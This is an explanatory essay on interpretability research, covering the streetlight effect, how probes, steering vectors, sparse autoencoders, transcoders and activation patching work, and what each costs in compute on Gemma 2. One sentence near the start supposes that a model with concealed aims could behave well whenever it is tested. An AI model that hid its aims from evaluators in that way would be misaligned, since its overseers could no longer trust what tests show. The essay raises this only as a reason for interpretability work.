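# Compute budgets and the streetlight effect in interpretability research

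## The streetlight effect and the methods of interpretability

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where searching is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a street lamp. When they find nothing, the policeman asks if this is where the keys fell. The man says they fell somewhere in the park, but the light is over here. The earliest printed version known to O'Toole (*Joke*, 2013, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list) appeared in the Boston Herald on 24 May 1924. In that version, the man lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue and is searching Copley Square.

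The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the story to scientific method in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). He named the habit "the principle of the drunkard's search" and thought it spoiled much of the effort in the behavioural sciences. The same book contains his "law of the instrument", which says that a small boy with a hammer will find that everything needs pounding. In research, relying on a familiar tool and searching in the easiest place tend to go together, since a researcher's instrument usually determines what they can see. Noam Chomsky later told the story more forgivingly, saying that science looks under the lamp because it has no other choice.

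Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so researchers have to work out what computations a network performs after it has been trained. This matters for safety because behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot show that it lacks one, and a model with concealed aims might behave well whenever it is tested.

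Interpretability researchers have applied the streetlight metaphor to their own work. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a language model already tiny by the standards of the time, predicts which of two names should end a sentence. The post that introduced the study to other researchers acknowledged that choosing such a tidy, algorithmic task was "streetlight interpretability". *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) still lists simplified tasks and small models among the field's technical weaknesses.

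The demands of a method may determine which claims about models get tested. Besides computer time, Barez and colleagues count researchers' hours, experimental complexity and slower iteration among these demands. Computer time is the easiest to measure, and the methods differ in it by many orders of magnitude. Every method can confirm or refute only certain kinds of claim about a network, and some of the least demanding methods work only if the network stores information in a simple geometric form. If researchers mostly run those methods, they will mostly learn about whatever has that form, and they may mistake the rest for noise or never notice it.

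### Activations, layers and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then passes the vectors through a stack of layers that recompute them. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer for a given token. Activations change with every input, while the parameters are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterward.

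Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention module moves information between tokens. Each of its several attention heads computes how much every token should draw on the tokens before it. The MLP handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's activation by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

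Neither part overwrites the vector that comes in. Each adds its output to it:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (MLP output of layer ℓ)

The running sum h is the residual stream. After ten layers it holds the starting vector plus everything that ten attention modules and ten MLPs have added. This is a great convenience for the researcher, who can split the stream into contributions and ask what each one was for. (The equation omits normalisation, a rescaling step that most models apply before each part.)

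A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French or a line of code containing a bug. Early researchers hoped to find one neuron per feature. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity, and researchers shifted their attention from single neurons to the activation space as a whole. Barez and colleagues deliberately don't specify what shape a feature has in this space, and define it as a geometric structure that predicts the presence of a concept and also affects what the model does with that concept.

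Most methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that features are directions in activation space. The dot product of an activation with a feature's direction (multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results) measures how strongly the feature is present. The hypothesis covers only some features in its weak form and all of them in its strong form, which makes an activation a weighted sum of feature directions. Nonlinear structure here means any representation or computation that no single direction, or sum of independent directions, describes well.

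### Superposition, with numbers

If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a network with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream could hold at most 4,096 features. The superposition hypothesis is that networks exceed this limit by using almost perpendicular directions. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, but the geometry behind it is easy to check by hand.

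Take an activation of only two numbers and try to store three features in it. Point the three directions as far apart as a plane allows, 120 degrees from one another:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.866)  C = (−0.5, −0.866)

If only A is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.866), and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right two features appear, but at half their true strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel, the activation is (0, 0), and the information is lost. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features, provided that the features rarely occur together.

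This trade-off is far better in higher dimensions. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or roughly 0.016. If we drew 100,000 random directions in that space, we would expect fewer than one of the five billion pairs to overlap by more than 0.1. But small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. With 100 other features active at strength 1, the interference on any one reading is typically around √100/64, or 0.16, which a threshold can remove. With 4,096 others active, the interference is as large as the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that each token involves only a few of the many features the network can represent.

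### What each method takes in and gives out

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label for each input, such as whether a sentence is true or false, from the network's activations. A linear probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, so its weights amount to a single direction per label. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or may be encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot decode. A probe with a hidden layer can test for the second possibility, but it may compute the answer itself from other information in the activation.

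A steering vector is a direction used to change a model's behaviour. Researchers usually compute it by averaging the model's activations over each of two sets of prompts and taking the difference. In Barez and colleagues' example, the average over prompts that a model refuses minus the average over matched prompts that it answers gives a refusal direction r. During a later run, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αr, where α sets the strength, and observes whether the model refuses more or less often. Because the researcher intervenes, a steering experiment provides evidence about cause, unlike a probe's accuracy. But it tests only one direction, and other structures could also matter for refusal.

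Probes and steering vectors both require someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It takes in a very large number of unlabelled activations from one place in a network and gives out a dictionary of directions, along with a recipe for writing any activation as a sum of a few of them. The SAE is itself a small network with two steps. For an activation x, the encoder computes a list f of feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

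f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, the W's are matrices and the b's are vectors of constants, all of which the SAE learns. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. The list f is much longer than x, often by a factor of dozens or more, and training adjusts the matrices to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

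The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which dᵢ is the i-th column of W_dec, ‖dᵢ‖ is its length, and λ is a number the researcher chooses to set the penalty's weight. The goal is to keep the number of active features small, but a count changes in whole-number jumps and has no useful gradient for training, so the penalty uses the sum of strengths instead. It includes ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to match, leaving just as many features active.

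The two-dimensional example above is a tiny SAE with A, B and C as the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, and with the constants set to zero. The activation (1, 0) gives f = (1, 0, 0), a perfect reconstruction and a loss of λ. The activation for A and B together gives f = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The reconstructed vector points in the right direction but is half the correct length, so the loss is 0.25 + λ.

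*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the same equations at full scale. The team trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Training does not label the features, so the team interpreted them by looking at the texts that activated them most strongly. For a selection of features, they also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade from 0 to 3 how well a proposed description fitted the text. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code and discussions of deception.

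Templeton and colleagues also gave several reasons for working on the residual stream halfway through the model. It is smaller than the MLP layer, so the SAEs took less compute to train and run. The other reasons concerned where the features they were looking for might be. They expected the choice to ease a technical problem with features spread over several layers, and they thought the middle of the network was likely to contain abstract features.

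An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder helps explain the computation by learning to produce an MLP's output from its input. Like an SAE, it has an encoder and a decoder, and it represents its input as a long list of feature strengths that are mostly zero. Once it imitates the MLP well, a researcher can trace which input features lead to which outputs without untangling the MLP's own neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers, so one feature can represent information that would otherwise appear as a new feature in each layer.

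Activation patching is an experiment on the network itself. It takes in two prompts and a component to test, and gives out a number for how much that component matters to the answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* relied on causal interventions of this general kind. Its task has sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Run the model on that prompt and record how far its score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John"; suppose the gap is 3. Next, run a second prompt in which Mary does the giving, and save the output of one attention head. Finally, run the first prompt again with the saved output in place of that head's own, and let the rest of the network carry on as usual. If the gap falls to 1, the effect of the head is 3 − 1 = 2. In symbols, with M for the measured gap, S for the component and h̃ for the saved activation:

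effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced by h̃)

Patching one component at a time tests only that component, so a full map of a network takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects of many patches at once. It multiplies the gradient, which is the rate at which M changes for a small change in an activation, by the difference between the two saved activations. The estimate would be exact if M changed linearly between them.

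With enough patching, researchers can assemble a circuit, a set of connected internal components that together produce a behaviour. The circuit for the two-name task in *Interpretability in the Wild* has 26 attention heads in seven groups with different functions. Circuits can also be made of SAE or transcoder features, in which case they rely on the same assumptions as the dictionary about how the network represents things.

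### Counting compute

To compare the prices of these methods one needs a common unit. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs that it takes to train a model, and for transformers a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

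The 6 is the approximate number of FLOPs that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass, which determines how the parameters should change, adds about 4 more because it computes gradients for both the activations and the parameters, and each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside the attention modules, which add little unless the texts are very long. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the count includes only the parameters each token uses.

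Take a model with 9 billion parameters and a training set of 8 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

A chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second would take about 240,000 hours to do that, and a thousand such chips would take about ten days.

The interpretability share is the compute spent on interpreting a model divided by that model's training compute. Collecting activations from a finished model requires only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. Running a billion tokens through the 9-billion-parameter model and saving one layer's outputs takes 2 × (9 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a share of about 0.004%. Because the share also depends on training compute, the same run would have a share of about 0.04% if the developer had trained the model on a tenth of the text.

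## When cheap methods bias a field and when they do not

Starting with the easy questions is usually sensible. A test that needs little compute gives an answer sooner and often helps a researcher decide which more compute-intensive question is worth the effort. Three conditions turn this habit into a bias. First, ease of testing is not correlated with importance, so searching the easy places finds what matters only by luck. Second, people treat untested hypotheses as unlikely. Third, they generalise results beyond the area searched.

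A low-compute search is less useful when the easiest things to study aren't the most important, but this doesn't itself create false beliefs. Those come from how people interpret the results. Someone who searches under the lamp, finds nothing and decides that the keys are probably in the park hasn't made a mistake.

### A toy model

Suppose a laboratory wants to explain 100 behaviours of a network and has 100 units of compute. Hypothesis A is that a single direction controls a given behaviour, and a test of it costs 1 unit. Hypothesis B is that some nonlinear structure controls the behaviour, and a test of that costs 100 units. A is true of 30 behaviours, B of 60 and neither of the other 10, but the laboratory doesn't know which are which. The tests never err, and each correct explanation is worth 1 point. The budget covers a test of A on every behaviour or a test of B on one:

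A on all 100 behaviours: 100 × 0.3 × 1 = 30 points

B on one behaviour: 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points

Testing only A is better by a factor of 50, even though B is true twice as often. This matches a known result about search. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a searcher who opens boxes one at a time, where each box has a probability p of holding the target and takes time t to search. If searching the right box always finds the target, the fastest strategy on average is to open the boxes in order of p/t, highest first. If the targets also differ in value, the natural extension is to rank tests by probability times value, divided by compute. The first 100 units should then go to B only if explaining a behaviour through B is worth more than 50 times as much as explaining one through A.

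Testing B also becomes the best choice for a second 100 units, because the laboratory has already run all the low-compute tests of A. A failed on 70 behaviours, and B is true of 60 of those, so the failures raise the probability of B for each one from 60% to about 86%.

Now suppose the laboratory spends only the first 100 units and publishes only its successes. The literature then contains 30 behaviours controlled by single directions and none controlled by nonlinear structure. A reader who ignores the selection will conclude that networks generally work through single directions, when single directions control only 30% of the behaviours. The reader may also mistake the lack of published cases of B for evidence against B. Nobody tested B, so there would be no published cases whether B was true of 60 behaviours or of none. Publishing the 70 failures would correct much of this without extra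 compute.

The model has so far assumed that the low-compute test never errs. If the test came out positive for a fifth of the behaviours that B explains, perhaps because one direction captures part of a nonlinear structure, the literature would contain 42 findings in favour of A, 12 of them wrong. Errors like these can cancel out a large saving in compute. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) modelled drug discovery as a series of tests whose scores correlate more or less closely with success in patients. When good candidates were rare, a change of 0.1 in that correlation could offset a tenfold or hundredfold change in how many candidates a laboratory could screen for the same money. When the correlation was very low, screening many times more candidates hardly helped.

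### What a failed search shows

Tests also miss things that are there. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, two ships listened for its flight recorders' beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. Sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed. Stone, Keller and colleagues then mapped where the wreck might be and revised the map for each failed search, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). They multiplied each location's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. Searchers using the map found the wreck in 2011 after a week. A published comment on the paper, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), points out that the listening ships had apparently covered the crash site. Anyone who had ruled out that area because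 it had already been searched would have missed the wreck again.

The same arithmetic applies to a linear probe. Suppose a researcher thinks a network is equally likely to represent some property or not, and the probe finds nothing. If the probe would detect the property 90% of the time when present, the probability that the network represents it falls from 50% to about 9%. If the property is probably stored in a nonlinear form, and the probe would detect it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47%, so the researcher learns almost nothing from the negative result even though the probe uses the same compute.

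### A promising result can stop a search

The laboratory in the toy model worked alone. Researchers who can see one another's results have a further reason to stay with what is easy to study. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this reason through a model, an experiment and a study of genetics.

In their model, several people choose among projects over two rounds. Everyone sees the results of the first round before the second, and any number of people can collect a project's full value. Their example has five people and five projects, each worth 0 with probability 70%, 6 with probability 10% and 15 with probability 20%. If the five people start with no information, they try five different projects in the first round. They have a 67% chance of finding at least one worth 15, and each earns about 14.6 on average over the two rounds.

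Everyone might instead learn at the start that one project is worth 6. An unknown project is worth 3.6 on average, so trying one means giving up 2.4 in the first round. The chance of finding a 15 to use in the second round is worth only 0.2 × (15 − 6) = 1.8. So everyone takes the 6 twice and earns 12, and nobody finds a 15. The group ends up worse off, even though the information was true and each person used it rationally, because nobody counted how their own exploring would benefit the others.

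In the experiment, 180 participants in groups of five searched five mountains for gems. When players could share a gem's value freely, revealing a medium-value gem at the start cut the share of unknown mountains they explored by 39 percentage points. In rounds that contained a diamond, the chance that anyone found one fell by 56 points. Earnings fell by only about 5%, so the players would hardly have noticed that they were missing diamonds. Revealing a low-value gem had no significant effect. The harm from a medium-value gem shrank when at most three players could profit from the same mountain, and disappeared when only the first could.

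For the genetics study, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores the evidence linking genes to 5,519 diseases in publications from 1980 to 2019. They compared diseases whose best genetic lead by 2000 was middling with diseases that had only weak leads. The diseases with a middling lead were 10.5 percentage points less likely to reach a breakthrough, which the team defined as a gene with a score in the top tenth. The gap was 16.5 points among the quarter of diseases with the fewest scientists and was not significant among the quarter with the most. In one of their examples, Tangier disease, a 1982 study found a moderate link to one gene, and researchers did not identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Gardner syndrome had only weak early leads and received a similar number of publications, but researchers found its gene in 1991.

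Hoelzemann and colleagues found that a middling lead went with a longer delay even among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, which is evidence against the explanation that diseases with middling leads simply had no strong gene to find. They also made use of human genes with a counterpart in mice, which are cheaper to study and enter the literature 2.6 years earlier on average. For each disease, they treated the share of these genes that were middling as a nearly random influence on what scientists found first. This gave a drop of 60 points, but the comparison group included diseases that already had their breakthrough by 2000, so the figure probably overstates the harm done by a distracting lead.

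A method that partly works might similarly keep interpretability researchers from looking for alternatives. If linear methods had failed completely, more researchers would have tried other approaches.

### Attention and importance

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) studied what determines how much attention a human gene gets. They predicted the number of publications on each of 12,948 genes from 430 chemical, physical and biological features, such as how abundant a gene's products are in various tissues. Most of the features that mattered make a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, which rose to 0.87 when the team added research on related genes in other species. History also mattered, since the 16% of genes known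 by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The study found that 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication.

The popular genes are to some extent also the important ones, which would justify some of the extra attention. The most studied genes were about three to five times more likely to show signs of importance, such as a statistical link to a human trait, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least studied. Attention may not need to be proportional to importance, so the gap between these figures is only a rough measure of bias. The genes without a full publication provide better evidence. Data that could guide an experiment already existed for 83% of them, so the obstacles that had once kept researchers away could no longer explain the neglect.

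Cheap, broad experiments do not remove this bias by themselves. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that experiments measuring thousands of genes at once often identify understudied genes as hits, but that researchers drop these genes when they summarise and write up the results. Users of a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features face a similar choice about which ones to describe.

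### Methods tested on a known machine

Nobody fully understands human genes, so we can't say exactly what geneticists have missed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system whose workings are already known. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, while it started up three video games.

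Jonas and Kording first disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time. Losing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest mattered for only some games. These transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which the games happen to use differently, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has a transistor for Donkey Kong. Next, Jonas and Kording compared the activity of single transistors with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors tracked the brightness closely, including five already known to have no direct role in setting it. Finally, they broke the whole chip's activity down into six components, treating each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of them. Some components matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals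 are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording noted that this method could find only linear relationships, while transistors, like neurons, also have important nonlinear ones.

All three analyses have close counterparts in interpretability. Disabling a transistor resembles activation patching, matching activity to brightness resembles labelling a feature by the inputs that activate it, and the six components resemble a very small SAE dictionary. On the chip, each analysis produced tidy results that could have been mistaken for understanding if nobody had already known how the chip worked.

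A trained network differs from an engineered chip, though, and a video game is a poor choice of behaviour to study because it uses so many functions at once. Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. This supports using the narrow tasks that critics of interpretability complain about. The exercise is also hard to repeat on trained networks. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes doing so but concedes that nobody has a ground-truth description of the algorithms such networks learn.

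### When convenient systems work

Biologists study fruit flies largely because flies are cheap and breed quickly, yet many of the results also apply to humans. In 1984, Jeffrey Hall, Michael Rosbash and Michael Young isolated a fly gene that controls the daily rhythm. Its protein builds up during the night and breaks down during the day, and humans have a similar mechanism (Nobel Assembly, 2017). *A large-scale in vivo screen to investigate the roles of human genes* gives two more examples, the Toll and Hedgehog signalling pathways, which biologists discovered in flies and later found in humans, where they play a part in various diseases.

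A list of successes leaves out the fly results that led nowhere. *Unraveling Novel Mechanisms of Neurodegeneration Through a Large-Scale Forward Genetic Screen* gives a fairer count, because the screen it describes began with random mutations in flies. Of the genes it identified, 93% had human counterparts, compared with about 60% of all fly genes. In 2014, 31% had a counterpart that researchers had linked to a single-gene human disease, and in 2018 about 50% did. The screen favoured genes essential to the nervous system, which evolution tends to preserve, so other fly genes would probably have human counterparts and disease links less often.

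Flies and humans have common ancestors, which gave biologists a reason, independent of convenience, to expect results in flies to transfer to humans. They also checked whether the results did transfer. Such checks are needed even for animals more closely related to humans. *Improving basic and translational science by accounting for litter-to-litter variation* (2012) recounts that several treatments for the nerve disease ALS worked in a standard mouse model and then failed in clinical trials. Small language models share an architecture and a training method with large ones, so interpretability researchers have some reason to expect their results to transfer, but they also need to check case by case.

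### What bias would look like in interpretability

A lopsided literature would not by itself show that the field is biased, because a skew can have other causes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability, does warn that narrow scope may lead to cherry-picked achievements. But Digital Scholarship's *Streetlight Effect in PubPeer Comments* quotes a study of PubPeer, a website where scientists criticise published papers, in which an apparent bias did not hold up. Open-access journals were 33% more prevalent there than in the world's literature, as one would expect if critics mostly read what is free, but the effect disappeared once the researchers normalised the figures.

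A fair test for bias would compare how much attention researchers give each behaviour with how important it is, as Stoeger and colleagues did for genes. People who don't know which methods suit which behaviours could rank the behaviours by how much they matter for safety. It would be evidence of bias if researchers neglected highly ranked behaviours more than the cost of studying them could justify, and kept neglecting them after that cost fell.

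To learn how people interpret results, one could check whether researchers report in their papers the cases where a linear method failed, and whether they conclude from such a failure that the network doesn't represent the property at all. One could also collect general claims about how models work that are based on a few behaviours, and test them on behaviours chosen at random. Frequent failures would show that the claims were too general.

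The most direct evidence would come from running expensive tests where cheap ones have failed. In the toy model, B was true of 60 of the 70 behaviours on which A failed. Suppose a sceptic thinks the right number is 5. A test of B on a randomly chosen failure has an 86% chance of a positive result if the number is 60 and a 7% chance if it is 5, so a positive result favours 60 by 12 to 1 and a negative result favours 5 by 6.5 to 1. A few expensive tests could therefore reveal a great deal about what the cheap ones miss, as long as researchers choose the cases at random rather than picking those where the expensive method looks likely to succeed.

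## What interpretability costs, by method and as a share of training compute

Ranking tests by value per unit of compute requires knowing how much compute each one takes. Gemma 2, a family of three open language models from Google DeepMind, is a good example because researchers at two companies have published compute figures for interpreting it. The family's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), lists the 9B model as having 9.24 billion parameters, 42 layers, and a residual stream that holds d = 3,584 numbers. The model trained on 8 trillion tokens. From these figures, training took about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, and running the finished model on one token takes about 1.85 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs.

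### Probes and steering vectors

Nearly all the compute for a probe goes into running the model on the labelled texts, so for n texts of t tokens each

probe cost ≈ 2 × parameters × n × t.

A forward pass over 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each takes 1.85 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs on Gemma 2 9B, or about four billionths of the model's training compute. A chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second would finish in about four seconds.

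Fitting the classifier to one saved activation per text adds almost no compute. Each pass over an activation takes about 6d FLOPs, so a hundred passes over all 1,000 activations take about 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs, a millionth of the compute used by the forward passes. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons takes a thousand times as much compute to fit, which is about 0.1% of the total. The difference in compute is therefore too small to affect the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe, though the risk that a nonlinear probe computes the answer itself is still a reason to prefer a linear one.

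Finding a steering vector takes forward passes similar to those for the probe above. Testing it can take more compute than finding it, because the researcher has to generate text while applying the vector. Generating a thousand 200-token answers takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, twice as many as the probe.

FLOPs don't measure the work of assembling labelled data, which a probe may need for each new concept. Templeton and colleagues count this in favour of SAEs, because after training an SAE once, researchers can search it for any concept with a few well-chosen prompts. In several case studies, they also built probe directions from the same few examples they had used to find an SAE feature. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. So few examples are a hard test for a probe, though, and they did not conclude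 that probes are generally worse.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE with M features, trained on activations of d numbers, has two matrices with d × M entries each. Multiplying an activation by one of them takes 2dM FLOPs, and training does the equivalent of six such multiplications per token. The forward pass through the encoder and decoder accounts for two. The backward pass accounts for four, which compute gradients for the decoder's weights, the encoder's weights, the feature strengths and the SAE's input. Hence

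SAE training cost ≈ 12 × d × M × tokens.

The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives the same answer, since the SAE has about 2dM parameters.

The largest published application of this formula to Gemma 2 is Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for all three models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe SAEs with 131,072 features that they trained on 8 billion tokens. For one of these on the residual stream of the 9B model, the formula gives

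12 × 3,584 × 131,072 × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs,

or 0.01% of the model's training compute. The team processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight chips of an older Google design, so one SAE would take about a day.

Collecting the activations takes additional compute. Running 8 billion tokens through the whole 9B model takes 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, more than three times what the SAE itself needs. Stopping at the middle layer halves that. But a single full pass can supply activations for every layer, and researchers can reuse them for SAEs of other sizes, so later SAEs on the same model take much less compute than the first.

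Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer of the 2B and 9B models at three places per layer, and three layers of the 27B model. They put the total at over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, so the total is more than 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), instead gives about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, which is 6.65 × 10²² FLOPs, about the same amount.

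The formula also comes close to this total. Adding up 12 × d × M × tokens for every combination of size, layer and place in the release gives about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. There are more than 400 such combinations but over 2,000 SAEs, because the team trained several versions of each with different levels of sparsity. Training five versions of each combination would take 6.0 × 10²² FLOPs, about half of it for the SAEs with 131,072 features on the 9B model, which the team trained at all 42 layers and all three places.

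Dividing 6.65 × 10²² FLOPs by the collection's 30 million features gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per feature, roughly the compute used for the single probe above. An SAE therefore takes no more compute than probes when someone wants millions of features, but tens of thousands of times as much when they want to know about one property, even at a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues say that many of the features probably overlap, which would make the compute per distinct feature higher than this average.

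Training can take much less than 12dM per token because only a few features are active on any token, so most of the multiplications involve zeros. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote sparse kernels, low-level programs that skip the zeros. The encoder's forward pass still has to check every feature, which takes 2dM, so these kernels can reduce compute by at most a factor of six.

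SAEs need little compute per feature because they assume the linear representation hypothesis, which lets them represent each feature with one vector for reading it and one for writing it. If each of 131,072 features instead needed its own detector with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, training the detectors on 8 billion tokens would take about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs for just one layer of the model, or 5% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. No standard method works this way, but the estimate shows why limited compute favours linear assumptions in large searches. Searching for millions of unnamed nonlinear features could take a very large amount of compute, although testing one nonlinear hypothesis with a probe takes little.

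### Cross-layer transcoders

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder needs one vector of d numbers to read from its own layer, and another for each layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, a feature writes to about L/2 of them on average. With M now standing for the number of features in all layers together,

CLT training cost ≈ 6 × d × M × (1 + L/2) × tokens.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that set out Anthropic's method for tracing circuits with CLTs, estimated the compute for two runs on Gemma 2. The first has 2 million features and 1 billion tokens on the 2B model, which has 26 layers and d = 2,304. The second has 5 million features and 3 billion tokens on the 9B model. The formula gives

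2B: 6 × 2,304 × (2 × 10⁶) × 14 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

9B: 6 × 3,584 × (5 × 10⁶) × 22 × (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs

against published estimates of 3.8 × 10²⁰ and 6.9 × 10²¹.

To turn the published estimates into shares, we need the training compute of the 2B model as well. Despite its name, it has 2.61 billion parameters, and it trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs. The shares are

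2B: (3.8 × 10²⁰) / (3.1 × 10²²) ≈ 1.2%

9B: (6.9 × 10²¹) / (4.4 × 10²³) ≈ 1.6%.

Leaving out the parameters that convert tokens to vectors, as some counts do, raises them to 1.6% and 1.7%.

The CLT for the 9B model would have about 394 billion parameters, 43 times as many as the model itself. It would still take little compute to train because it would train on only 3 billion tokens, while the model trained on 8 trillion, about 2,700 times as many. Dividing 43 by 2,700 gives the same 1.6% of the model's training compute.

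Ameisen and colleagues estimate that the runs would take about 210 and 3,844 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, if it reaches half its peak speed. At an assumed rental price of $3 per hour, they would cost about $630 and $11,500. Both sums are small for a large developer, though real projects also involve failed runs and repeated runs with different settings.

A run can also take far more chip time than an estimate from its FLOPs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, using 300 million tokens. The formula gives about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 20 H100 hours at half of peak speed, but the run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100 hours. Moving data between chips is one likely reason. Ameisen and colleagues warn that CLT training needs far more network bandwidth than training a separate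 transcoder for each layer.

If the number of features per layer stays the same, a deeper model has more features and each feature writes to more layers. The compute required therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth, so going from 42 layers to 100 multiplies it by nearly six. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report the same quadratic growth in *Gemma Scope 2*, and they used sparse kernels to make it approximately linear. Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented such kernels, but thought the kernels could cut the FLOPs by a factor of up to L/2, where L is the number of layers. For the 9B model, a 21-fold cut would bring the share of training compute down to about 0.07%.

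Even with sparse kernels, McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest of the five models they covered, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They also saved time by starting these CLTs from SAEs and transcoders they had already trained on single layers. Sparse kernels don't solve the memory problem, because the number of CLT parameters still grows with the square of the model's depth, and the team had to split the decoder across many chips.

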